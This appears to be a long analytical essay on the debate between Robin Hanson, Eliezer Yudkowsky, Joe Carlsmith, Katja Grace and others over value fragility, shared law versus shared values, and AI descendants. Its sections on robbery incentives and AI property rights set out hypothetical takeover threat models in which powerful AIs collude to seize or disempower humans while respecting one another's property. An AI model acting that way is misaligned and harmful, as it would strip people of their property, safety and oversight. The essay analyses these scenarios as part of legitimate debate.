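As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose value has ten components, each scored from 0 to 1. The total could be the average of the scores, their product, or the lowest score.

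| Future | Average | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten components at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| All ten at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

If value is the sum of ten equal components, losing one removes a tenth of the total. Losing one removes all of it if the components multiply, and even moderate shortfalls in every component then greatly reduce the total. This matters for Hanson's preference for a vast, strange future over a small, familiar one. A future a thousand times larger than ours would be well worth having if it scored 0.9, but it would have no value at any size if it scored zero.

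Yudkowsky's position is best modeled by treating consciousness, contact with reality and novelty as multipliers of total value, and many other components as additions to it. Losing any of the three multipliers would then leave a future without value, but losing one of the other components would not. Carlsmith's friends who would accept endless bliss evidently don't treat novelty as a multiplier. We can't determine mathematically whether Yudkowsky or these friends are right.

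The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* applies the lowest-score rule to a hundred components, including friendship, love and autonomy. If the programmers forget autonomy, the AI never raises it above zero, and the world is terrible. The post also describes an error that does little harm. If the AI has the full list plus an extra preference that can never add more than one point to any world, it will choose a world at most one point worse than the best, which is a small loss if the best is worth thousands.

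Values can be "slightly wrong" in two ways. A description of them may leave out one word in a hundred, or a utility function may be off by a small amount for every outcome. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the first kind of error, which can be disastrous. The second kind can't be, because a function that is nearly right about every outcome is nearly right about extreme ones too.

Leaving out a value entirely may not be fatal if the thing valued comes about anyway. One commenter on the post pointed out that the modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide, though nobody is trying to maximize it. Someone replied that industry mass-produces only a few of all possible molecules. This suggests asking whether a mind would need each component of value for other purposes. It would probably need knowledge, but probably not humour.

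Some value systems aren't fragile. Someone who cared only that there be no suffering would find a universe of paperclips close to ideal. A person who wants only that at least one paperclip exist would be satisfied with a future run by a paperclip maximizer, although a future run for her would fall far short of the maximizer's goal.

### Whether it takes a single dominant mind

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that a slightly wrong goal, pursued relentlessly, would make the universe dull. But he thought only a mind with an overwhelming and lasting advantage could pursue a goal that way, because any other mind would have to keep up with rivals. If he is right, much of the dispute about values depends on the earlier dispute about foom. Hanson, who doubts that one AI will overpower everyone, could then accept the fragility argument and still not worry much.

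Another commenter applied this to boredom. Parrots, dogs and people suffer when they have nothing new to do, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. He observed that animals that get bored tend to live long and face changing conditions, so they need to learn. As long as intelligent minds compete, they will keep changing one another's environment, and learning will remain useful. In the slot machine analogy, the payouts keep changing, so the gambler has to keep trying new machines.

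His observation gives good reason to expect that our descendants will keep exploring, but less reason to expect that they will enjoy it. For example, a trading firm's software may search for new strategies every night without enjoying novelty.

The wider question is which values competition would preserve. A third commenter sorted human values by the conditions that support them. He thought nearly any goal-seeking mind would want resources, and evolving creatures would want to survive and reproduce. Individual identity and the fear of death belong to creatures that can't copy their minds, honesty and reputation matter to those who can't directly prove what they believe, and music and humour come from intelligent creatures that reproduce sexually. Ems can be copied by the thousand, so they would already lack the condition that supports individual identity and the fear of death. Somebody replied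 that it doesn't matter how many values survive if a critical one is lost. That is right if the others are worth nothing without it, so the third commenter would have to show that competition protects those critical values.

Carlsmith is also not convinced that having many powerful minds solves the problem. He imagines an ecosystem of AIs that maximize staples, thumb-tacks and other office supplies, fighting and trading with one another. This might be better than a universe with only paperclips, but he asks how much better. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably strike bargains and act together as a single agent would. The future would then be a compromise between their goals, with no share for anyone who wasn't part of the bargain.

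A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that if adding powerful beings with different values to the world were bad for us, ordinary births would be too, because each newcomer reduces our share of power. Yet he doubts that he would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion. He makes an exception for newcomers who are warlike, stand outside our culture or form a coalition against us. This exception is large, because people benefit from a bigger population mainly through trade and shared institutions, and both are in doubt when the newcomers are much more powerful than we are.

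Fragility also becomes less of a threat if the dominant minds care even slightly about what others want. An AI that devoted a billionth of a galaxy to humans could still give them a great deal. A commenter on the post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* accepts the claim in the title but disputes that an AI would care so little about humans that it killed them all. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. A small amount of concern for others might be easier to get right than a complete specification of human values, and it would let people go on pursuing those values themselves.

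### Whether humans are fragile to one another

The extremal Goodhart argument doesn't depend on what kind of mind is optimizing. In *An even deeper atheism*, written after an essay on Hanson's complaint that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other", Carlsmith asks what happens if we apply the argument to humans. People's values differ, and if one person became all-powerful, made his values consistent and rearranged the galaxies to suit them, the result might be terrible by another person's standards.

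Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. They read the same blogs and agree about most practical questions, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Even the classical utilitarians could disagree among themselves about exactly what the best pleasure is. Carlsmith also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a route through the city and end in opposite suburbs.

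Taken far enough, the reasoning rules out everyone else's values, and then those of one's own future self, who might read a book or fall in love and end up with slightly different values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many people's values would lead to something far better than paperclips. But he asks which step keeps the argument from reaching that conclusion. Hanson made a related objection in his 2025 review, that the argument proves too much.

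Yudkowsky's side could reply that humans would converge if they thought long enough, because they have similar brains and upbringings. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. There is a little informal evidence for the weaker claim that humans can hold quite different values without finding each other's worthless. In Lantz's version of the 2023 conversations, Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine, though not delighted, with a galactic civilization that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributes this to the specific features of biological humans. If people in general would say the same after learning what those values involved, that would count against fragility as a general law but leave open how it applies to minds less like ours.

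Carlsmith also suggests that we should not expect each other to have the same utility function. Societies have always managed without this, partly because courts, elections and rival powers prevent any one person from gaining unchecked control. He warns that this is limited comfort, because AI may upset this balance of power, and those who care about good outcomes still need enough power to protect them.

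### How much detail to preserve

Hanson describes what we value at increasing levels of abstraction, from a particular song to anything complex that rewards skill. The more abstractly we define what we value, the stranger our descendants could be and still satisfy us. This bears directly on Yudkowsky's demand that they inherit our values in detail.

When Hanson complained that no principle determines where to stop, Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. Hanson replied that we can infer someone's values from his choices only for choices close to those he has actually made. If a man picks jazz over rock every evening, we still know very little about whether he would trade all music for an art form that nobody has invented, and he may not know himself. Hanson says he has no strong feelings about such distant choices.

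This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to write down human values for a powerful mind to pursue. It doesn't make the paperclip universe any better, since that universe has no songs, no music and nobody to enjoy them, so it fails at every level. The level matters for the cases in between. A civilization of ems who work twelve hours a day and feel little when a copy ends might keep our most abstract values and lose most of the particular ones, and we can't tell from Yudkowsky's three examples how much of its worth would be left.

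## Hanson's case for shared law over shared values

Hanson thinks law could protect us without our having to settle the hard question of how much of our values our descendants must keep. In his October 2009 post on law and values, he argues that people who expect to live alongside powerful robots should want everyone to accept the same law for settling disputes, and should worry much less about what the robots want.

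### Choosing a country to live in

Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like to have around. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill, with no values of their own. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all his human privileges.

He thinks this is a bad way to choose, and compares the choice to picking a new country after having to leave your own. You would want to know some people there, sell your skills, buy good things cheaply, and not have to fear for your life or property. You wouldn't look for a nation of sickly, stupid people so that you could feel superior to them, or pick one by its typical answers to the World Values Survey.

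Hanson says that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, we should think of them as immigrants and trading partners. We should want them to be law-abiding enough to keep the peace and as capable as possible, since capable partners have more to offer. Once they are vastly more capable, we will be more like people choosing a country to retire to. Our skills will be worth little, so we will depend on the robots respecting our property. He thinks that in such a rich world, our retirement income should buy "a comfortable if not central place".

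He allows some exceptions. People may have *meddling preferences*, caring what others want even when it doesn't affect them. Tastes also matter for goods that get crowded, so a hiker has some reason to prefer neighbours who dislike hiking. But she benefits from neighbours who share her taste in food, because local shops will then stock more of it. Newcomers who can vote might overturn the law, and very unhappy ones might revolt. Still, Hanson thinks peace and productivity usually matter more than shared tastes.

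Hanson's argument requires robots to have reasons to obey the law whatever their values, so it doesn't depend on building them to value obedience itself. One commenter had asked why, if we can build robots to value obeying the law, we wouldn't give them other good values too.

### Robots as foreigners

The philosopher David Chalmers warned in a paper on self-improving AI that a powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster by our standards. He added that even an AI that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence could not be expected to keep humans around in the long run. Hanson replied in April 2010 with *Seek Peace, Not Values*, which asks what reasons we have to fear foreigners and whether those reasons apply to robots.

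Hanson thinks an evolved fear of strangers explains much of our fear of robots but does little to justify it. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and acted like them, so it was probably safest to kill an unexpected stranger on sight. Trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between very different people. The parties need to know what behaviour to expect from one another and be able to translate one another's languages, but they can want different things.

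He takes two other fears more seriously. The first is that rich robots might outbid our descendants for scarce things such as houses with sea views. Hanson replies that we should then hope their values differ from ours, since robots who prefer mountains will leave the coast to us. The second is that robots might start wars or steal. He says we have reduced war and theft mostly by getting better at making commitments and monitoring one another, both of which depend little on similarity or empathy.

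Readers evidently took Hanson to mean that robots' values make no difference, because he added a note denying it. He wrote that obsessing over how far their values differ from ours "distracts us from worrying effectively". He would rather we mix with robots, so that many alliances include both, and use the same institutions to keep the peace among robots, among humans and between the two.

### Why the strong might leave the weak alone

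Hanson's argument depends on humans and robots sharing the same legal institutions. If robots had one legal system for themselves and another for dealing with humans, they could abolish the second without endangering the first. If the same courts and contracts protect everyone, robots who rob humans also weaken their own property rights.

Hanson had set out the reasoning in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, written a day after the 2009 post because commenters kept asking about extermination. He quotes his 1994 essay about uploads (another word for ems), in which he asked why short people don't rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. His answer is that blond people might be next, and that short people have close friends who are tall. Retirees are likewise weak and mostly don't work, but robbing them would take organization. They would hear of the plan early and suggest other victims,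 and everyone else would wonder who was next.

Hanson thinks that if robots stay well integrated into society and gain power gradually and lawfully, they will have no more reason to exterminate us than we have to exterminate retirees. His 1994 essay warned against confining uploads to separate places, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs would each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as corporations can.

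### When robbery would pay

Katja Grace at first doubted that law could restrain robots much stronger than humans. She partly changed her mind after working out when it would be worthwhile for robots to rob humans.

Let *V* be the value of a human's property to a robot, *C* the cost of stealing it, and *T* the value of whatever the human would produce with it. At first glance, a robot strong enough to steal will do so if

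V − C > T

This will probably hold soon after robots overtake us, since a robot could replace the human cheaply and use the property better. But Grace points out that this reasoning covers one robot and one person, and a society has many of each. Under law, a very large group commits itself to siding with anyone whom others try to dominate. Robbers then have to recruit a majority in secret, and anyone they approach may report them. If they succeed, they also make the next raid easier to organize, and some of them may be its victims. Adding the expected punishment, *P*, and the expected loss from future raids, *F*, changes the condition to

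V − C − P − F > T

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The robots considering the raid own 2,000 units of wealth, and the humans' property is worth 100 units to them. In the middle column, the robots expect to lose 3% of their wealth in later conflicts.

| | No law | Shared law, blurred groups | Shared law, sharp divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the property (V) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
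| Cost of stealing (C) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected punishment (P) | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Loss from future raids (F) | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Net gain from stealing | 95 | 5 | 75 |
| Value of what humans produce (T) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Does stealing pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column reflects Grace's main worry. If an obvious line separates humans from robots, each robot can expect the others to take its side, so it fears punishment less. The robots can also treat the raid as a special case that nobody will repeat. She therefore hopes for a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, which would make the line harder to draw.

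The numbers also show why retirement is riskier than trade. If the humans produce nothing, *T* falls to zero, and the gain of 5 in the middle column makes stealing profitable. Greater robot wealth discourages stealing. If the robots owned 4,000 units, future conflicts would cost them 120 and the raid would leave them 55 worse off.

Grace also objects that the safety of retirees, which Hanson cites, is weak evidence of what law does by itself, because people may leave retirees alone out of compassion or conformity, which robots might lack. She suggests looking instead at people who get little sympathy, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression is that they usually fare much better than they would without law, though she says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

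### A law that leaves humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that robbing humans would endanger property among AIs. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. They might also be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting one another's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all trust, and humans would be too limited to take part safely. The table shows this case in the column with the sharp divide.

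Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI labs, defends a version of Hanson's view in *The case for AI property rights*. He points out that the other 49 American states could change the constitution to seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else's property would then look unsafe too. He also doubts that AIs will be able to read one another's minds reliably, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

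The podcast host Daniel Filan challenged Assadi on this in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Filan said that Alaskans do useful work but future humans may do none, so AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that an AI that is useful today will probably become obsolete and live on its savings, as humans will, so it has reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob the unproductive.

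This reply is stronger than the comparison with hens suggests, because no farmer expects to become a hen. But it works only if AIs expect to become obsolete. Filan suggested that AIs may be much easier to upgrade than people, and an AI that expected endless upgrades would have little to fear from the rule. Assadi also concedes that his argument fails in a "foom" scenario, where one AI rapidly surpasses everyone else, because that AI would need nobody's cooperation. Hanson's argument also fails in that scenario.

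In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans will become the retirees of the em world. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that even a 0.5% chance that each generation of ems seizes human property would add up to about 40% per human year. That figure requires roughly a hundred generations in a year. If typical ems run a thousand times faster than humans, as Hanson estimates, and a generation lasts 25 subjective years, there would be forty generations in a year and the risk would be about 18%. Hanson replied that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee, and that he can say little about what happens after the em era, which he expects to last a year or two.

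### Whether law depends on values

Grace agrees with Hanson that it needn't matter if a robot likes different things for itself. But people who want AIs to share our values usually mean that the AI should care about *our* getting what we want. She says this would be far better in principle than trading with it, just as a person would gain more if everyone in the world economy wanted above all to please her than if they only sold her things.

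Grace still thinks law deserves more attention, because values are hard to check. Customers can't easily tell whether a very intelligent machine has the values its maker promised, but they may be able to tell whether it follows simple rules. We already hold companies to rules in this way. It is hard to find out whether a firm gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and nearly impossible to find out whether its break policy is the best one by everybody's values. She makes an exception for an AI so powerful that only its programmer has any say, because then its values may matter most.

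Chalmers makes the same exception for far less extreme cases. In *The Singularity*, his reply to commentators including Hanson, he says that humans may have too little to offer much more intelligent AIs, and that the AIs may have little incentive to respect human law. Whether they respect it will depend on their motives. Carlsmith also doubts whether legal incentives would bind them.

In a 2023 conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson told Scott Aaronson that someone worried about being killed in a foreign country should look at its law more than its culture. Aaronson objected that a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have needed to look at both, because law and culture change together. He said you can probably trust whatever laws powerful beings make if their values are close enough to yours, but if their values are fundamentally alien, there may be no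 law that protects you.

His example is a hard one for Hanson. German Jews were well integrated into German society, with friends, business ties and relatives by marriage among non-Jewish Germans, yet the government still used law to separate the two groups.

Hanson replied that corporations and government agencies serve us because law and competition make them, not because they share our values. Aaronson objected that corporations consist of people, whom we can blame when something goes wrong. Hanson thought this made little difference, since a company that could profit from something and get away with it could typically find employees willing to do it. He argued that we can hold executives accountable because the law provides ways to do so, and that it could do the same for AIs. Aaronson remained sceptical.

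Corporations show that law can restrain a powerful organization whose aims differ from ours, but courts and police can overpower any one company. Once AIs are much stronger than all human institutions, only other AIs could enforce the law against them, and those AIs would have to consider enforcement worthwhile. Both men were more comfortable with a near future in which AIs stay in close contact with the people who build and use them.

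### What law would leave undecided

Even if Hanson is right that law will protect the lives and property of everyone alive when the robots take over, the rest of the future could still be worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Assadi observes that even a paperclip maximizer might obey the law if it couldn't win a revolution alone. It could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. Humans might then live safely and comfortably on Earth while it legally turned unclaimed galaxies into paperclips.

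Caring about those galaxies is what Hanson called a meddling preference in his 2009 post, one of the exceptions he expects to matter little. But Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile is almost entirely about such preferences.

Law could give people some influence over the wider future. In a journal comment on Chalmers's paper, Hanson proposes strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations can save for themselves and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks descendants would hesitate to break such contracts for fear of weakening all the others. He admits that the law now enforces few bequests of this kind, because people dislike letting the dead control the living.

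The more of the future people owned, the more of it they could shape this way. Retirees who spend all their investment income keep the same capital while the economy grows, so their share of it halves each time it doubles. In an em economy that doubled every month, their share would fall to less than a thousandth of its starting size in ten months.

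## Loyalty to a lineage and the cost of preventing change

If the economy grows as fast as Hanson expects, minds unlike ours will soon own nearly everything, even if they respect the property of retired humans. Hanson thinks we should treat their success as our own, because they will be our descendants. He also thinks any government able to keep them from becoming strange would do more damage than their strangeness would.

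### The fertile factions test

Hanson uses *partiality* to mean favouring one's own side along some dimension of difference, such as family, nation or kind of mind. In Lantz's paraphrase of the 2023 conversations, Hanson says evolution couldn't work without some partiality, since each variant has to promote things like itself. But he doubts every partiality people feel is worth keeping, and in *Fertile Factions* (2023) he proposes a way to sort them.

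A faction, in his sense, is a group that we favour more than our own interests justify. It is *fertile* if its members carry more of your genes or memes (cultural traits that people copy from one another) than other people do. Suppose 30% of the people in your church share some habit of yours, and only 10% of outsiders do. If children copy their parents, ten children born to church members will include, on average, two more with the habit than ten born to outsiders. Families, nations, religions, professions and fandoms are all fertile.

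Your generation is not fertile in Hanson's sense, because enriching your contemporaries at your descendants' expense doesn't spread your genes or memes. Later generations will carry them too. Promoting your gender doesn't spread your genes either, since every child needs a mother and a father. A reader objected that selfish people could ruin the world for everyone in a hundred years and still leave their own great-grandchildren in charge of the wasteland. That would spread their genes, but only because they favoured their own families, which Hanson already counts as fertile.

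Hanson focuses mainly on factions that resist expansion into new territory. Such a faction might want to ban anyone from leaving Earth, for fear that settlers will grow rich and turn Earth into a backwater. But everyone's genes and memes are still on Earth, so a ban would not increase anyone's share of them. Hanson makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to do unusually badly in space.

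This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on that exception. In the example, Earth has 10 billion people, a tenth of whom share some trait of yours, and settlement would add another 90 billion.

| | Number with the trait | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 1 billion | 10% |
| Settlers have the trait as often as people on Earth | 10 billion | 10% |
| Settlers have it half as often | 5.5 billion | 5.5% |
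| No settler has it | 1 billion | 1% |

A ban protects the trait's share only in the last two cases. Even without a ban, the number of carriers rises more than fivefold when settlers have the trait half as often.

Hanson applies the same reasoning to creating artificial minds, which he sees as an expansion into the space of possible minds. They could hold many of our memes, share our laughter and loyalty, and join our religions and fandoms. If so, someone who opposes creating them is like someone who opposes settling the solar system. But the reader who imagined the wasteland also suggested that artificial minds might share nothing with us, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. Grace similarly objected in conversation that Hanson was offering vast resources to descendants so changed that she might find no value in them. The table also assumes that the newcomers leave Earth's 10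 billion people alone.

### Why Hanson counts AIs as lineage

Hanson expects AIs to inherit a great deal from humans. In his Quillette essay, he uses "genes" for whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. For billions of years those parts were mostly DNA, but he thinks that for at least the last ten thousand years most human "genes" have been in culture. People want AIs that can share their world, so they are giving them friendship, music, markets, law and much else. Those AIs will tend to pass the same things on to the successors they help build.

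Hanson told Grace that ChatGPT already cares about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars*, because we made it care. She thought it could only pretend to care, and only briefly. He answered that its descendants would really care, and would still be arguing over Plato and Aristotle long after us.

Some critics told Hanson that "descendant" was only a metaphor, since AIs have no DNA. In a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he insists that he means it literally. He argues that Darwinian selection works on anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency. If you kick a pebble into other pebbles and they roll the same way, they are technically your descendants, though they share almost nothing with you and soon stop. A novel that leads other people to write similar novels is a better descendant. The descendants most worth indulging, he says, are those who inherit most from us,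 most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likeliest to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will probably do very well by these standards, but an AI that killed everyone would do terribly on avoiding harm to our other descendants.

A reader of that post pointed out that instinct and tradition have taught people to care about biological children, and that using the same word for AIs doesn't make people care about them. Hanson's own account of human motives strengthens this objection, because he says our values are a mess of habits and predicts only that distant descendants will come to want descendants as such. He tells Quillette's readers that fighting one's descendants for their strangeness is "a huge evolutionary mistake", but it is a mistake relative to a goal that few of those readers have.

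### Whether evolution can tell us whom to favour

Aaronson told Hanson that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can settle which partialities we ought to have. Hanson replied that the test could supply a moral reason. He had told Mowshowitz that it is hard to know what one wants, so a theory that predicts a desire might be some reason to endorse that desire.

His examples make this hard to accept, because they show that people needn't keep or reject a partiality or desire according to whether it spreads their genes. He lists race among the fertile factions, but notes that our society has strong norms against favouring one's own race, and he doesn't propose dropping them. He also thinks our minds extended a useful loyalty to particular groups into a general loyalty to whoever resembles us, much as they extended an interest in fertile sex to many kinds of infertile sex, but few couples who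 learn this will give up contraception.

Hanson makes a better argument in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), written after more than a dozen of these conversations. He argues that if people recoil from AIs only because their evolved minds overgeneralize, the feeling is poor evidence that AIs are bad. He adds that philosophers already distrust intuitions that reflect a hidden bias toward one's own group. He also says that being on the autistic spectrum probably makes him less horrified than most people by unfamiliar styles of thought, though he doesn't think this makes him wrong.

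This argument works against people who fear AIs merely for being different. Mowshowitz defended his partiality on other grounds. He agreed with Hanson that he was using the line between biological and artificial minds as a stand-in for other differences he cares about, and said he would be confused and upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AIs to. If he is wrong about AIs, his mistake is a bad forecast and has little to do with how his loyalties evolved.

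Hanson thinks partiality explains most of the disagreement about AI risk. People who feel more partial to humans tend to expect AIs to be more selfish, deceptive and able to coordinate a revolt, and he takes this correlation as evidence that partiality drives these opinions. He concedes that the opinions can also cause the partiality. Someone already convinced that AIs would be deceptive would have good reason to side with humans, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of who is right.

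Aaronson also distinguished wanting one's group to dominate from wanting it to continue to exist. He thought far more people would accept the second, which is enough to object to human extinction. Hanson was still arguing his case in September 2026, when he published "Don't Other AIs" on Overcoming Bias.

### What would survive of us

Hanson uses *legacy* to mean a feature of the present that later generations keep because it became locked in, such as a city's location or a language. He thinks much of what we pass on will be of this kind. He expects our AI descendants to differ from an alien civilization's AIs as much as we now differ from those AIs' biological ancestors.

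Mowshowitz worried that stronger competition makes everything more alike. Hanson replied that evolution produced an enormous variety of organisms, even though someone reasoning from first principles might have predicted a single best one for turning sunlight into living matter. He thinks a bigger economy will likewise have more specialized niches and more legacies. Mowshowitz answered that variety drops sharply wherever humans have put land to their own use. Hanson attributed this to the simplicity of human needs, but if powerful AIs turn out to have simple needs too, they could reduce variety in the same way.

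Carlsmith (2024) points out in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that even a future full of legacies might keep little that we care about. London still stands where the Romans built Londinium, but its people don't worship Roman gods. The site lasted because moving a city is expensive, whether or not the site is what the Romans would have chosen to preserve.

Mowshowitz concluded that we should decide which legacies matter and try to lock those in. Hanson warned that locking things in too early can block improvement in many other directions. Places that refuse change have usually lost out to places that allow it, so he thinks anyone who doesn't control the whole world should be wary of trying to prevent it.

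Hanson told Grace that it would be unfair to restrict what our descendants become. He compared them to children, whom we raise to be like us but also allow to choose for themselves. He also asked her to imagine people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like. Grace said the engineers of 1960 did build the computers they wanted. Hanson agreed, but said they hadn't tried to bind everyone after them, and hadn't put off building anything for twenty years while they thought. He doubted they would have learned much by thinking alone.

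Carlsmith questions whether steering the future wrongs anyone. In his example, a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never exists. He adds that training today's AIs is less like choosing between buttons and raises more serious worries about brainwashing. He shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling future people, but thinks that if uncontrolled change would really make the future worthless, people who care about the future have reason to exert more control.

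### A government strong enough to stop change

Hanson explains at the end of his post on evolved values that he wouldn't stop evolution to preserve our values, because the drawbacks would be too great. Such control would take a strong government over the whole civilization. He thinks a society that stayed the same while the universe around it changed would seriously risk rotting, clinging to old values as its influence shrank. And the arrangement would last only until the society met aliens who had kept growing.

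Such a government would have to keep everyone close to home, since nobody can enforce rules on colonists around other stars for long. Hanson told Grace that the first interstellar colony would end the era when a whole civilization could debate which changes to allow. Our descendants could then fill roughly the nearest million galaxies over the next billion years. He calls civilizations that expand this way "loud" or "grabby", and those that stay in their own solar system "quiet". He fears that people will choose to stay because they are afraid of what growth might turn them into.

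*Our Future*, a collection of Hanson's posts, includes one from March 2021 about what a quiet civilization would leave behind. Hanson expects expanding aliens to arrive here in roughly a billion years. If we were gone by then, they might study remnants on the Moon or Mars, or data stores we had left for them, to learn how other civilizations behave. He asks whether readers find that legacy exciting. He later added that a quiet civilization might do more by sending messages that help expanding ones coordinate before they meet.

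In a later post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, he goes further and names a stable, restrictive world government as the biggest remaining part of the "great filter", his term for everything that stops dead matter from becoming a civilization visible from far away. He thinks even a full-scale nuclear war today would not be a permanent obstacle, because life on Earth has about half a billion years left to produce another civilization. But a government that had outlasted technological innovation would only need to maintain its control to remain an obstacle. He also admits that letting colonists go would leave Earth exposed to their strange and powerful descendants.

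A commenter pointed out that the same half a billion years that would give life time to recover from a catastrophe would also give a government time to fall. This is a problem for Hanson because the government must prevent escape throughout that period, and no human institution has lasted even a hundred-thousandth as long. Hanson could reply that future governments will have better tools for repressing dissent, but his forecast still requires extraordinary stability.

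Preventing change also may not require a world government. Hanson's standard example of a technology held back by fear is nuclear energy, and Aaronson added genetic engineering and psychedelics. Countries restricted all three without forming a world government. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* applies this point to a lasting halt on AI. It quotes Nora Belrose's warning that the global government needed for a ban could lead to permanent tyranny, but argues that we should give more weight to a boring future in which regulation stifles one field while the rest of society carries on.

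Such restrictions might delay one technology for decades, but they would not stop value drift, which comes from the many changes in how people live. Preventing those changes would be far more intrusive. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against freezing human values than against restricting particular kinds of AI.

Mowshowitz agrees that global governance is unfamiliar and dangerous, but he would accept it because he thinks the alternative may be an AI that destroys everything good. Lantz suggests that both men fear a state that a civilization can fall into and never leave. For Hanson that state is a frightened government that forbids expansion, and for Mowshowitz it is a universe that an AI has rearranged to suit itself.

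### The long reflection

Several philosophers have proposed delaying large, irreversible changes until humanity has worked out what it wants. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a low level and keep it there. It would then enter a *long reflection* on what is worth pursuing, and only afterwards set out to achieve its potential. Ord mentions redesigning human biology as a step that might have to wait. He estimates that the reflection would take centuries or more, while the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years.

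Hanson attacked the idea in his October 2021 post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He says its supporters treat irreversible change as something rare that a society can postpone. In his view, many small choices are correlated across people and over time, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are impractical to undo. Society came to be built around the car, for example, because one family after another moved to the suburbs and shops and employers followed, without anyone having decided on the overall result. To prevent such changes for centuries, a government would have to supervise ordinary life far more closely than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

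He also thinks the period of reflection, though meant to protect human values from unexamined change, would itself change them. After generations in a static world devoted to discussing values, many people would come to see that world as ideal and want to stay in it. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, possibly forever.

Ord anticipated part of this, warning that a single world government could bring global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would prevent catastrophes better. Hanson replies that minimal rules may be enough to stop a few specific disasters, but not irreversible change in general. Supporters could narrow the proposal to a few momentous steps, such as sending out the first interstellar colonists. Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited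 time might be possible.

By his own figures, a temporary delay would make very little difference to how much space our descendants fill. If they expand at half the speed of light for a billion years, starting a million years late would reduce the distance they reach by 0.1% and the volume they fill by about 0.3%. But even a 1% chance that the reflection never ends would mean an expected loss more than three times as large. The case for waiting thus depends on how reliably people could end the wait and how much it would improve the future.

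In the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant preferred even an endless reflection to the destruction of humanity by AI or the severe drift that might come from editing and copying ems. The participant added that most of human history was very static compared with the last two centuries, so people may be well suited to a static society. Another said that Hanson doesn't want the future to go well by present human values. In replies that are evidently his own, Hanson said that he does have values, and that the Age of Em contains a great deal of what he values, probably more than today's world. He also said that he would choose an unconstrained Age of Em over an eternal long reflection, and that he has little confidence that whatever constraints people adopted after reflecting would improve later ages.

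### What Hanson would not accept

These replies show that Hanson would not be content with just any future. He had said that he wouldn't much mind if AIs eventually went their own way, just as a person might not mind a grandchild who ignored instructions about how to use an inheritance. Mowshowitz replied that there is a wide range between being sad about what a grandchild does with the money and wishing the grandchild had never been born. He asked how bad the future would have to be before Hanson wished we hadn't built AI.

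Hanson answered that it would have to be worse than humanity living on for some number of years and then going extinct. He didn't give the number, and said he finds such value judgments very hard to make. He was clearer that a future of vast uniformity would disappoint him, since the universe already looks uniform to him and he hopes for something better. If the AIs made something complex out of the universe, with many interacting parts, he would find that interesting.

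Yudkowsky also thinks a monotonous universe would be a terrible waste. But complexity is a much less demanding standard than his, since a vast ecosystem of competing machines could meet it without anyone in it enjoying anything. The taste for complexity is also a human one, and the fertile factions test doesn't explain why our descendants should satisfy it.

Hanson hasn't had to rely on this standard much, because he expects competition to produce variety and thinks a paperclip universe is implausible. He is willing to accept modest precautions in case he is wrong. In 2023 he supported legal liability for foom, insurance against robots taking most jobs, and a requirement to train AIs on secure operating systems. By the time of his episode of Daniel Faggella's podcast, *Robin Hanson - A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he had a firmer condition for a worthy successor, that it be adaptive.

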